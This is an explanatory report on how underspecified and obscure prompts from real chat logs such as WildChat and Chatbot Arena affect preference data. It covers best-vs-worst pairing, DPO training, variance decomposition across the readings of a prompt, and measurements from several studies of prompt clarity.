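# Underspecified and obscure user prompts in preference data drawn from real chat logs

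## How a chat log becomes preference data

Preference data records which of two answers someone judged better. Each entry, called a preference pair, holds a prompt (the message a user sends to a chat model such as ChatGPT) and two responses, with the better one labelled "chosen" and the worse one "rejected". Developers train chat models on thousands of these pairs so that the models learn to favour the kind of answer people prefer. Many developers take their prompts from logs of real conversations, which cover a wide range of requests. However, many messages in these logs never say what the user wants, and nobody can judge which response is better without some idea of what the user wanted.

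Suppose a user pastes these lines into a chat window and presses enter:

```
import os
import platform
import sys
import secrets
from threading import Thread, Event
```

A real user submitted an emergency shutdown script and asked for it to be improved. *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to select prompts for preference training, places this prompt in a group of 140 similar ones, some of which consist only of code, without a request. According to the study, models respond to such prompts by rewriting, completing or reviewing the code, or by explaining it in plain language. Each response assumes a different plausible interpretation of what the user wants. An explanation is of little use to someone who wanted a bug fixed, and the code alone does not show what the user wants.

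### Underspecified, obscure and open-ended prompts

A prompt is underspecified when it omits something a judge needs to tell a good response from a bad one, such as the task, format, length or audience. Yu and colleagues give the example of a logged prompt that reads "write script for delegating fb group". The user doesn't name a programming language or explain what the script should delegate, or to whom.

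A prompt is obscure when it is so underspecified that a reader cannot tell what task the user is asking for. The bare code above is one example. Another is a logged prompt that sets a scene in a school literature clubroom, gives the characters some lines of dialogue and ends there.

An open-ended prompt has a clear task but many good answers. One user, for example, asked for four detailed fictional versions of Silicon Valley in 1940. A judge might like several very different answers equally well, but would still know what to look for. A procedure that measures only how much the responses differ can easily fail to distinguish an open-ended prompt from an obscure one.

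### The main sources of logged prompts

Most of the logged prompts discussed here come from four collections. Suh and Chang (2026) report the sizes below in *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, based on the copies they downloaded.

| Collection | Who gathered it, and how | Period | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (4.8M release) | The Allen Institute for AI and academic partners, through free public chatbots | April 2023 to July 2025 | 3,199,860 conversations |
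| LMSYS-Chat-1M | The research group LMSYS, through its demonstration site and Chatbot Arena | April to August 2023 | 1,000,000 conversations |
| ShareGPT | ChatGPT users, who posted their own conversations on ShareGPT.com | Varies by copy | 76,920 records in one widely used copy |
| Chatbot Arena (140K release) | The platform itself, from visitors comparing two models | April to July 2025 | 135,634 votes, with the conversations |

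According to the Allen Institute for AI, the makers of WildChat, the dataset that matters most for what follows, put two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running on GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other on GPT-4, and later added newer OpenAI models. Users got free access in return for agreeing to the publication of their chats. The current release is called WildChat-4.8M after the full collection of about 4.8 million conversations, but the public version leaves out about 1.5 million that a filter flagged as toxic. It was still the largest public release in November 2026, according to *Worth the Wait?* (2026), and *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) reports that collection continues.

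Even the figure of 3.2 million overstates how varied the conversations are. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, removed duplicates, conversations already in the earlier one-million release, and everything not in English, which left 1,016,665 conversations. After they also removed conversations containing seven-word sequences that recur across the collection, 247,830 remained. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, trace much of the repetition to what look like automated requests that reuse the same template with new text to translate or label.

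The people who wrote the remaining conversations are not typical either. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Among the least active users of each service, programming made up 14.5% of conversations in WildChat and 5.1% in Copilot, and creative writing made up 21.6% and 3.5%. Yu and colleagues take their examples of pasted text with no request from code and fiction, so WildChat may well contain more of these prompts than an ordinary consumer chatbot would receive.

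Unlike the other three, Chatbot Arena has logs that already include preferences. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that voting is voluntary, so the data cover only visitors who chose to vote. The site, now called Arena, reports more than 700 million conversations and 82 million votes, but the public share is much smaller. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) uses a log of 1,799,991 votes up to August 2024 and two smaller files that include the models' answers, with 106,134 votes from June to August 2024 and 135,634 votes from April to July 2025.

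Results from one of these collections may not carry over to another. Suh and Chang trained a classifier to identify which of seven collections a conversation came from, using only the user's messages. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Accuracy fell only a little when they matched pairs of collections on topic, type of request and length.

### From a logged message to a pair

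The pipeline in Yu and colleagues' study is a fairly standard one, and the bare code can follow it from start to finish.

The first step is to clean the prompts. The researchers began with more than 250,000 from WildChat, discarded those not in English, and removed around 70,000 that opened with the same instructions for writing image descriptions. This left about 190,000 distinct prompts, all of them the first message of a conversation. Keeping only first messages is convenient but discards anything the user clarified afterwards. If someone pasted code, received an explanation and then wrote "no, fix it", the data includes only the pasted code. Many datasets are also screened further at this stage, by rules or by ratings of the prompt. The researchers used 20,000 prompts for their main experiments, having found that a larger set brought little further improvement.

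The next step is to generate new responses, since the log holds only the original chatbot's reply. Yu and colleagues used Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that they also meant to train. They sampled 64 responses per prompt, with enough randomness that the responses would differ. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study that varies one part of a preference dataset at a time, used eight responses per prompt, four from the model in training and four from other models. When a prompt contains only a script, one response may explain it and another may rewrite it.

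Somebody or something must then score the responses. The logs themselves give little help. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, took 10,000 WildChat exchanges and used a language model to classify what the user wrote next. About 82% of these follow-up messages expressed no opinion of the previous answer, 17% were negative and 1% positive. Developers therefore bring in a separate scorer, of which there are three common kinds:

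- People. HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 10,000 prompts with two responses each, has human ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, which Yu and colleagues combined into one weighted score.
- A reward model, which is a model that developers train to give a response a score standing in for human preference. Yu and colleagues mainly used one by the name of ArmoRM.
- An AI judge, which is a language model with instructions to score a response or pick the better of two. In a second experiment Yu and colleagues had the much larger Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct score each response from 0 to 10, ten times over, and took the average.

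Averaging the judge's scores may be unnecessary. He et al. found that models trained using a single score did better than those trained using the average of five, by 1.9 points across their benchmarks. They also found that scoring responses one at a time worked better than showing the judge two together.

None of these scorers wrote the prompt, whereas a Chatbot Arena voter did and presumably knows what the pasted code was for. A hired annotator has to guess, and a reward model will return a number whether or not the prompt makes this clear.

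### Best-vs-worst pairing

When one prompt has many scored responses, a developer must pick two for the pair. The usual method, and the main one in Yu and colleagues' experiments, is best-vs-worst pairing, which uses the highest-scored response as the chosen one and the lowest-scored as the rejected one.

Suppose the model writes five responses to the bare code, and an AI judge scores them out of ten:

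| Response | Score |
|---|---|
| Explains what the script does | 8.1 |
| Returns a tidier version | 7.4 |
| Lists possible faults | 6.9 |
| Continues the script | 5.2 |
| Asks the user what they want | 3.0 |

The explanation becomes the chosen response and the question to the user becomes the rejected one. The reward gap, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is 8.1 − 3.0 = 5.1. The pair leaves out the three responses with scores in between. Sampling more responses can never shrink the gap, because a new response either raises the highest score, lowers the lowest score or changes neither. With 64 samples, the pair therefore shows the extremes of the model's responses to a prompt.

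A milder variant takes the rejected response from the 25th percentile of the scores instead of the bottom. In the example, the rejected response would then be the continuation of the script, and the gap would fall to 2.9. When Yu and colleagues tried this on their WildChat prompts, the average reward-model score on a validation set rose slightly, from 0.1830 to 0.1842.

### Training on the pairs

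Most methods of learning from pairs start from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning hidden strengths into the odds of winning a comparison. He and colleagues state it for language models as follows:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y<sub>w</sub>* is the chosen response, *y<sub>l</sub>* is the rejected one, and *r* is the reward, a number that measures how good a response is to that prompt. The logistic function σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>) converts any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, a judge has a 50% chance of preferring *y<sub>w</sub>*. The chance rises to about 73% if the reward for *y<sub>w</sub>* is higher by 1, and to about 95% if it is higher by 3.

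The formula includes the prompt but not what the user meant by it. If half the people who paste bare code want an explanation and the other half want a repair, the best it can do is give both the same reward, as if every user were indifferent between them.

In the older approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers fit a reward model to the pairs with this formula and then adjust the chat model to earn higher rewards. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023, skips the separate reward model. It treats the chat model's own probabilities as an implicit reward: a response counts as good to the extent that training has made it more likely than it was at the start. Putting that reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the quantity that training tries to make small:

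$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The term π<sub>θ</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, and π<sub>ref</sub> is the probability that a frozen copy from before training assigns to the same response. 𝔼 denotes an average over all pairs, and the constant β (0.1 in Yu and colleagues' runs) sets how much a change in probability changes the reward. The two models are identical at the start, so both fractions equal 1 and the loss on every pair is log 2, or about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one.

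The judge's scores determine which response is chosen and which is rejected, but they don't appear in the equation, so a pair with a score gap of 5.1 enters the loss in the same way as a pair with a gap of 0.1. The pair from the example pushes the model towards explaining bare code and away from asking what the user wants, even if the user wanted the code fixed.

### Three benchmarks

Researchers usually evaluate the trained model on sets of test prompts, and studies of prompt quality repeatedly use AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard, and WildBench. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's on 805 prompts from five datasets, and its length-controlled win rate corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard makes a similar comparison on 500 difficult queries from Chatbot Arena. WildBench uses 1,024 difficult queries from WildChat, and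 its AI judge scores each answer using a checklist for the task.

Yu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct on 20,000 WildChat prompts, including the unclear ones, and its scores improved on all three benchmarks. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 20.9% to 48.4%, its Arena-Hard score from 21.3 to 37.9, and its WildBench score from 33.1 to 41.5. The pipeline evidently works with unclear prompts in the data, but these figures don't measure how much better it would work without them, or how the trained model handles unclear prompts. WildBench breaks its score down into five kinds of task, including coding and creative writing, and has no category for prompts that state no task.

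## Which prompts leave the task unstated, and how common they are

To see what their filter removed from WildChat, Yu and colleagues used t-SNE, which places similar texts close together on a flat plot, to map the prompts before and after filtering. The filter discards a prompt when the rejected response is short or scores badly, or when the chosen and rejected responses differ widely in score. In six of the eight clusters they described, many prompts leave out the task or a detail that a judge would need. The table lists several possible interpretations for each.

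| Cluster | Prompts | Example | Possible readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripts | 804 | A scene in a school literature clubroom, with a few lines of dialogue | Continue the scene; rewrite it; comment on it; play one of the characters |
| Story excerpts | 279 | A man boasts that nobody can hypnotise him, and a colleague proves him wrong | Continue the story; summarise it; edit it; expand it into a full script |
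| Code | 140 | Bare code, or "improve this emergency shutdown code" | Explain the code; complete it; review it; tidy it; fix a fault |
| Short technical requests | 237 | "alignment in excel vb.net" | Explain a setting; write new code; correct code the user already has |
| Surreal scenarios | 52 | "What if Cartoon Network Made The Amazing World of Gumball: Next Generation" | Write an episode; outline a series; invent a cast; speculate about its reception |
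| *Freedom Planet* premises | 52 | "freedom planet what if Lord Brevon Wins" | Write a story; summarise a plot; discuss the video game's characters |

Yu and colleagues suggest most of the readings for the story excerpts and the code, and the others are inferences from their examples.

The scripts, the story excerpts and the bare code come closest to being obscure, although the text sometimes hints at the task. The excerpt about hypnosis refers to itself as a script, so the user probably wanted the model to write one. "Improve this code" states a task but leaves open whether the code should be faster, safer or easier to read. Other prompts in the code cluster are clear. In one that the filter kept, the user pasted disassembled code from an old MS-DOS game and asked the model to explain each function and suggest a name and a C signature for it.

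Many of the technical requests are under 120 characters long. In one, the user gets an "access denied" error when copying files to a remote server and asks how to fix it. The task is clear, but the right fix depends on the server and the account's permissions, and the user describes neither. The surreal scenarios and *Freedom Planet* premises are harder to classify. They are open-ended if the reader treats each one as a request for a story, but some contain no such request. Yu and colleagues can only guess that the *Freedom Planet* prompts were for a creative project.

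The prompts in the remaining two clusters state the task, so a prompt the filter removed was not necessarily unclear. One cluster has 646 prompts that ask for a very short reply to a chat message, and the other has 466 that mostly ask for a comic story about a fictional character. According to Yu and colleagues, the rejected responses were weak in the first cluster because short replies tend to be generic, and in the second because Llama tended not to give detailed answers. Together the two clusters make up 1,112 of the 2,195 prompts in the four clusters that the researchers linked to weak rejected responses.

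### Counting underspecified prompts

Since Yu and colleagues chose which clusters to describe, the sizes of those clusters can't show how common underspecified prompts are. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 3,580 queries from five datasets that researchers use to test language models. They read queries to develop a set of labels, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o apply them.

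| Label | Meaning | Example | Share of queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | Allows several detailed answers | Summarise recent work on mRNAs | 76.17% |
| Closed-ended | Calls for a specific, concise answer | Name the capital of France | 27.46% |
| Subjective | Depends on opinions or values | Name the greatest philosopher of the 20th century | 18.69% |
| Incomplete | Lacks essential information | Name the best team in the league | 18.27% |
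| Ambiguous | Has more than one possible meaning | Say what a transformer is | 1.87% |

The shares add up to 142% because GPT-4o could give a query more than one label. The question about the best team, for example, is "incomplete" because the user doesn't name the league, and "subjective" because fans would disagree even if they knew which league was meant. The labels are also somewhat rough. The shares for "open-ended" and "closed-ended" add up to 103.6%, so at least 3.6% of the queries received both labels, even though they look like opposites.

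Malaviya and colleagues count open-ended queries as "underspecified". This report uses a narrower definition, and its closest match is the set of queries that GPT-4o labelled incomplete or ambiguous. These make up between 18% and 20% of the sample, depending on how much the two labels overlap. This range doesn't show how many prompts are obscure, because "incomplete" covers both a question that omits the name of the league and a block of code with no question.

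Malaviya and colleagues got a much higher figure when they asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro whether each query needed further context before a model could answer it. All three answered yes for 1,881 queries, or 53% of the sample. Many of these queries state a clear task but omit details that a good answer could depend on. For instance, a request for help with a first pumpkin pie leaves out the baker's diet, the number of guests and the time available.

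Neither figure describes ordinary chat, because the sample is a mix of datasets that the researchers chose. It contains 2,500 queries from Chatbot Arena, 645 from AlpacaEval, 300 from ExpertQA, 78 from KIWI and 57 from MT-Bench. Real visitors wrote the Chatbot Arena queries, but they had come to the site to compare models. Specialists wrote the ExpertQA questions about their own fields. The MT-Bench questions were written as a test, and people who write test questions have good reason to state the task.

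### Measurements from WildChat

A more recent study, *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026), used GPT-4o to label 500 queries from a real chat log, WildChat. GPT-4o labeled more than 75% of them underspecified. Its instructions defined an underspecified query as one that lacks the detail needed for a concrete answer, and a correctly specified query as one that a model could answer without guessing the user's intent. GPT-4o also judged that 288 of the queries had several valid answers and that another 89 had infinitely many.

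This is far above the 18% that Malaviya and colleagues' judge labeled incomplete, but the two studies use different criteria. Kirsten and colleagues count "Why do people lie?" as underspecified because a psychologist and a philosopher would answer it differently. Malaviya and colleagues' scheme would probably classify the same question as open-ended. Much of the 75% may therefore consist of clear questions with many good answers.

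The sample also leaves out most of the prompts in the first table. Kirsten and colleagues kept only English queries of 15 to 100 characters that ended in a question mark. A pasted script or block of code would almost never pass, and neither would "alignment in excel vb.net". Excluding such prompts lowers the measured rate of underspecification, but the length limit raises it, since a question of 100 characters has little room for details about format or audience. The resulting figure applies to short questions and is weak evidence about messages that contain no question.

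Yu and colleagues' own figure covers every kind of first message, but it counts low-quality prompts in general, not only those with a missing task. They had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct score prompts from 1, "pretty useful", to 5, "harmful", for fine-tuning a language model. They told the models that a useful prompt should clearly ask a question, be concise and specific, and relate directly to the topic of interest or follow given instructions. They counted a prompt as low quality if both models gave it a 4 or a 5, and 22.9% of the unfiltered prompts met this standard. They report this as a share of 20,000 prompts, although elsewhere they describe rating only the first 10,000.

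A bare script fails the first of these tests, but so might a careful brief that isn't concise. The word "harmful" could also have led the raters to mark down prompts for offensive content. In a separate test, 12.27% of the prompts received at least one safety refusal. But the researchers also checked the scores by hand and found that the raters sometimes gave poor prompts a 2 or a 3. The 22.9% could therefore overestimate or underestimate underspecification.

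None of these studies counts obscure prompts separately, but the clusters allow a rough estimate. If the map shows the 20,000 prompts from the main experiments, as seems likely, scripts and story excerpts make up about 5.4% of them. This figure excludes bare code and any obscure prompts outside the clusters that Yu and colleagues described. It may also include some excerpts that hint at a task.

According to Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination*, 2.1% of the prompts in 355,575 comparisons from May to December 2024 were some version of "hi". A greeting states no task, but it is easy to answer, because almost any user would accept a greeting in return. It is harder to judge whether the model has then done what the user wanted. Hicke and Tomlinson each read a set of 300 WildChat conversations and marked whether the model had completed the user's task. They agreed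 on only 62% of the conversations they both labelled. The largest source of disagreement was conversations with no concrete task, such as one where the user says "Hi" and the model offers to help. One of them tended to mark these as completed, and the other did not.

### Why users leave the task out

Malaviya and colleagues suggest that users write underspecified prompts to save time or because they aren't sure what they need. Both reasons also apply to web search, where a few keywords are usually enough. "Alignment in excel vb.net" would work as a search query because the user could scan the results and pick the one that fits. A chat model normally returns one answer, so it has to choose one interpretation.

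How much this habit matters depends on the service. Hicke and Tomlinson classified what users of Bing Copilot, a chatbot attached to a search engine, were trying to do between April and September 2024. In the first ten days, 62.4% of conversations were simple lookups and 5.3% were attempts to reach a website, such as typing only "facebook" to open the site. By the last ten days, these shares had fallen to 49.2% and 1.7%. WildChat users hardly ever tried to reach a website, and lookups fell from 32.2% to 16.6% of their conversations over the study period. Search habits probably explain fewer of the unclear prompts in WildChat than they would in Copilot's logs.

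Some users treat the chatbot as a tool for continuing text. *AI Fiction in the Wild* describes how the most prolific fiction writer in WildChat would paste in a scene that broke off in the middle of a line of dialogue. In the example it gives, GPT-3.5 finished the line and wrote the rest of the scene. A user who has seen this happen doesn't need to type "continue this". The same person often started a new conversation with the same text, later adding part of the model's previous reply. Anyone who saw the whole series could easily tell what the user wanted, but a dataset that keeps each opening message as a separate prompt hides the pattern.

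Other prompts also lose their context. Malaviya and colleagues' "incomplete" label covers queries in which a word such as "it" or "that" refers to something outside the text. In an opening message, the missing item might be an earlier conversation, a document the user forgot to paste, or an image that a text-only log can't store. Yu and colleagues tried to avoid prompts with missing images when they had a model write new ones, and discarded any that contained words such as "image", "picture" or "graph". None of the studies discussed here measures how many logged prompts have lost an attachment.

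Anonymisation can remove information too. Automatic tools hid personal names, email addresses and similar details in WildChat before its release, and more were removed after other researchers found that some had remained. This probably makes few prompts obscure, since a request for a birthday message is still clear without the recipient's name. The loss matters more when the task depends on the name, as in a question about a particular author's style.

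### Heavy users and repeated templates

The number of unclear prompts in a log also depends on how often a few people repeat themselves. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, Zhang, Liu and August (2026) grouped about a million WildChat conversations by hashed IP address into 98,334 approximate users. They flagged 5,777 of these users (5.9%) as likely to be running a script because the same 120-character stretches of text kept recurring in their messages.

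Automated use takes up a much larger share of the later WildChat-4.8M release. Hicke and Tomlinson defined a template as a 500-character opening shared by at least 100 conversations, and found that templates made up 39% of the collection. The ten most common accounted for more than 15%. One of them, with 145,547 conversations, asks the model to turn a concept into a detailed prompt for the image generator Midjourney. These are the image-description prompts that Yu and colleagues removed before their experiments. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for exploring chat logs, shows Midjourney prompts as a separate cluster on its map of WildChat.

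Most of the common templates state their task at length, because their writers wanted the same kind of output every time. Repetition and underspecification are therefore separate problems, and removing repeated prompts can raise the share of underspecified ones. The Midjourney prompts made up more than a quarter of Yu and colleagues' original collection. If all of them were clear, removing them raised the share of unclear prompts by more than a third, even though the number of unclear prompts stayed the same.

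The 804 scripts probably have both problems. The example that Yu and colleagues print has the same setting and characters as the scenes by the prolific fiction writer, who was writing fan fiction about the video game *Doki Doki Literature Club!*. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild*, this person began the same story, or a nearly identical one, thousands of times over several months. Yu and colleagues kept only distinct prompts, but prompts that differ by a single word count as distinct.

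The numbers fit this explanation. The game's characters appear in 22,381 of the 573,453 English conversations in the first large WildChat release, or 3.9%. The script cluster makes up 4.0% of Yu and colleagues' prompts, if the map shows all 20,000. The two shares aren't fully comparable, since the first covers fiction that mentions the characters and the second covers prompts in script format. Still, one person may well have written most of the cluster. If so, in an unfiltered training set, that person's prompts would have more than three times the weight of all 237 short technical requests combined.

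The *Freedom Planet* prompts seem to have come from more people than the *Doki Doki Literature Club!* prompts. *Freedom Planet* appears in 5,204 conversations and stays among the most common subjects when the researchers count only one conversation per user, whereas *Doki Doki Literature Club!* drops sharply down the list.

People who use WildChat for fiction often repeat their prompts. Those with at least two fiction conversations repeated or nearly repeated an earlier opening prompt about 42% of the time on average. The figure was 69% for the most active 2% and 85% for the ten most active people. That top 2% produced more than 80% of all the fiction conversations. Counting only one conversation per user reduced fiction's share of the English data from 34% to 7.1%. All the estimates of underspecification above count prompts, and none shows how the share would change if each user were counted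 only once.

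## How an unstated task spreads responses and their scores

When a prompt leaves out the task, a model's responses can differ in what they attempt as well as in how well they do it. Yu and colleagues base their filter on the hypothesis that unclear prompts therefore produce more variable responses. Basic probability theory shows when this reasoning holds.

### Responses as a mixture of readings

Let *x* be the prompt, *y* a response and *z* one reading of the prompt, such as "explain this code". The probability of each response is then a sum over readings:

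$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

*p*(*z* | *x*) is the share of responses that follow reading *z*, and *p*(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability of a particular response among those. Nearly all responses to "find the bug in this code" follow one reading, while responses to code with no instruction are split among several. The formula groups finished responses by the task they carry out, so it holds even if the model doesn't settle on a reading before it starts writing.

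Different readings of a prompt can lead to the same answer. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, count a programming request as ambiguous only if two plausible readings call for programs whose outputs differ on at least one input. One example asks for a program that removes "duplicate occurrences" from a list. Given the list 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5, a program that drops every repeated number returns 1, 3, 5, while one that keeps a single copy of each returns 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. The researchers used language models to write four ambiguous versions of each of 1,304 tasks, and found that models often produced incompatible programs for the same wording on different runs.

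Interpretations of a request are easier to count in code than in prose, because researchers can run the programs and group those that behave alike. Jia, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Natural Language Requirements*, did this for a request to "swap cases of all letters, replace all vowels". An example in the request showed that the program should do both, one after the other. Only 10% of the programs sampled from the model DeepSeek-V3 did so, and the other 90% swapped the case of only the consonants. After the researchers' tool inserted the word "Additionally" between the two instructions, every program was correct.

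### How much of the variance comes from the reading

Suppose a judge gives each response a score *s*. The law of total variance splits the variance of the scores into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathrm{Var}(s \mid x, z)\big]}_{\text{within readings}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_z\big(\mathbb{E}[s \mid x, z]\big)}_{\text{between readings}}$$

The within-reading part is the average score variance among responses that attempt the same task. The between-reading part measures how far apart the tasks' average scores are.

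In an invented example with the same bare code, the model explains the code 50% of the time, refactors it (tidies it without changing what it does) 30% of the time, and looks for a bug 20% of the time. The judge wanted the bug found. Within each of these three readings of the prompt, scores have a variance of 1.

| Reading | Probability | Mean score | Distance from overall mean | Contribution to between-reading variance |
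|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the code | 0.5 | 4 | −1.4 | 0.5 × 1.96 = 0.980 |
| Refactor it | 0.3 | 6 | +0.6 | 0.3 × 0.36 = 0.108 |
| Find the bug | 0.2 | 8 | +2.6 | 0.2 × 6.76 = 1.352 |

The overall mean score is 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 5.4. The variance between readings is 2.44 and the variance within each reading is 1, for a total of 3.44. About 71% of the variance in scores therefore comes from the choice of task. If the user adds "find the bug" and the model always complies, the mean rises to 8 and the variance falls to 1.

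Now suppose the judge wanted an explanation, so that the mean scores are 8 for explaining, 6 for refactoring and 4 for finding the bug. The overall mean becomes 6.6, but the between-reading variance is still 2.44, even though the best response under the old judge is now among the worst. A wide spread may indicate that a prompt has several readings, but not which one the user had in mind.

A scorer that averages the two judges' ratings would give all three readings a mean of 6. The between-reading variance would be zero, so the bare code would look as clear as a prompt that states the task. A reward model trained on such mixed preferences could also score the three readings equally.

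### More samples, wider gaps

In best-vs-worst pairing, the gap depends on how many responses the developer samples as well as on how much their scores vary. If *F*(*s*) is the probability that a response scores at most *s*, the expected gap with *n* independent samples is:

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gap}_n] = \int \Big[1 - F(s)^n - \big(1 - F(s)\big)^n\Big]\, ds$$

The expression in square brackets is the probability that *s* lies between the lowest and highest of the *n* scores. For normally distributed scores, the integral is about 2.85 standard deviations for 8 samples and 4.7 for 64. The table applies the formula to the example, assuming that scores within each reading are normally distributed and ignoring the ends of the scoring scale.

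| Samples | Expected gap, "find the bug" | Expected gap, bare code |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.8 | 5.2 |
| 16 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 32 | 4.1 | 7.0 |
| 64 | 4.7 | 7.7 |

Going from 8 samples to 64 widens the gap by 1.8 points for the clear prompt and 2.5 points for the bare code. The clear prompt's gap with 64 samples is nearly as wide as the bare code's with 8, so gaps are comparable only when the number of samples is the same. Treating the bare code's scores as normally distributed and multiplying their overall standard deviation, 1.85, by 4.7 gives a gap of 8.7. This is a full point too wide because the scores follow a mixture of three bell curves, which is not a bell curve.

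Larger samples are also more likely to include rare readings. A reading that 2% of responses follow has a 15% chance of appearing among 8 samples and a 73% chance among 64. With 64 samples of the bare code, the chosen response will almost certainly look for the bug and the rejected one will almost certainly explain the code. Such a pair mostly teaches the model which task to attempt and little about how to find a bug well.

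In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained four models on pairs of the best and worst responses to each prompt, increasing the number of responses sampled per prompt from 5 to 200. If scores were normally distributed, this would widen the expected gap between the best and worst scores from 2.3 to 5.5 standard deviations. The models' AlpacaEval 2 results fluctuated or got worse.

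With 200 samples per prompt, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.18% when trained on pairs whose chosen response scored two standard deviations above the mean and whose rejected response scored two below. This was about three points better than best-vs-worst pairing. Narrowing the gap by using a rejected response one standard deviation above the mean lowered the win rate to 34.63%. The very worst responses, rather than wide gaps as such, seem to make poor training material. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a standard preference dataset, so the experiment doesn't test unclear prompts in particular. Xiao and colleagues report that real scores are often skewed or clustered. A mixture of readings of a prompt would produce clusters, but so would a task at which the model either succeeds or fails.

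In Yu and colleagues' experiments on WildChat, sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 8 barely changed the trained model's average validation score without filtering (from 0.1821 to 0.1831). With filtering, the score rose from 0.1860 to 0.1898. Larger samples may therefore make the score gap between the chosen and rejected responses a better guide to which prompts to remove, although the filter also uses the rejected response's length and score.

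The data also show wide gaps for some of the most obscure prompts. More than 75% of the pairs for the 804 film-style scripts had a gap above the median for all prompts. However, around 90% of the rejected responses to these scripts were short and scored below the median, so the wide gaps may partly reflect a few abrupt or careless answers. For the short technical requests, by contrast, both responses tended to score well, but the rejected ones were much longer and more complex. These pairs seem to reflect different guesses about how much detail the user wanted.

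### Unclear prompts with little spread

An unclear prompt widens the spread of scores only if the model's responses follow different readings and the judge scores those readings differently. In an example from Jia and colleagues, the request was to delete "repeating" connections from a network, which could mean deleting every connection that appears more than once or deleting only the extra copies. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 deleted only the extra copies, and all 20 failed the example in the request. When the request specified keeping only connections that appear exactly once, the model produced correct programs. Because all the original programs followed the same wrong reading, the between-reading variance was zero, and a filter based only on variance would have treated the original request as clear.

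Models often have strong defaults of this kind. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 20 requirements for each of three tasks: explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products. They included 10 of the 20 in each prompt and checked how often the answers met the other 10. In 41.1% of cases, the model met an omitted requirement at least 98% of the time. This share was 70.7% for format requirements, but only 22.9% for those that apply in particular circumstances, such as warning a traveller about the weather.

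A prompt can therefore omit a detail without causing much spread. But all of these prompts stated the task, so the figures can't show whether models also have a strong default when a prompt is just a block of code with no question.

### What happens when a prompt gains detail

In the same study, Yang, Shi and colleagues measured how much the success rate for each requirement varied from prompt to prompt. The standard deviation was 8.9 percentage points when the prompts omitted the requirement, more than twice the figure when they stated it. After the researchers controlled for conflicts between requirements, the standard deviation was 7.9 points with the requirement omitted and 0.8 points with it stated. This is good evidence that stating a requirement makes a model's behaviour more predictable. However, the study measured variation between prompts, whereas best-vs-worst pairing depends on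 variation among repeated answers to the same prompt.

Adding every possible detail to a prompt can make responses worse. Models met 98.7% of requirements on average when the prompt stated only one. When it stated 19, the figure fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A pass-or-fail score with success rate *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so if these rates applied to repeated answers, the fall to 85.0% would raise the variance of the score for a requirement from 0.013 to 0.128.

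*To what extent is ChatGPT useful for language teacher lesson plan creation?* (2024) found no simple link between how detailed a prompt was and how consistent the responses were. The researchers ran each of five prompts ten times and scored the lesson plans against 25 criteria. Plans from the same prompt sometimes differed widely, and one from the fifth prompt closely matched one from the less detailed second prompt. The extra detail refined a task that was probably already clear. In the model above, such detail may leave the between-reading variance unchanged because there was little to remove.

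Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of wording on a larger scale in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*. They gave 12 models ten versions of a request for uses of a plastic bottle and collected 100 responses to each version from each model.

| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
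| Version of the prompt | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Choice of model | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Repeated sampling from one model and prompt | 10.56% | 33.70% |

The remaining 12.07% of the variance in originality comes from particular combinations of model and prompt. Each response's originality score is an average over its roughly 48 ideas, so it hides much of the variation between individual ideas.

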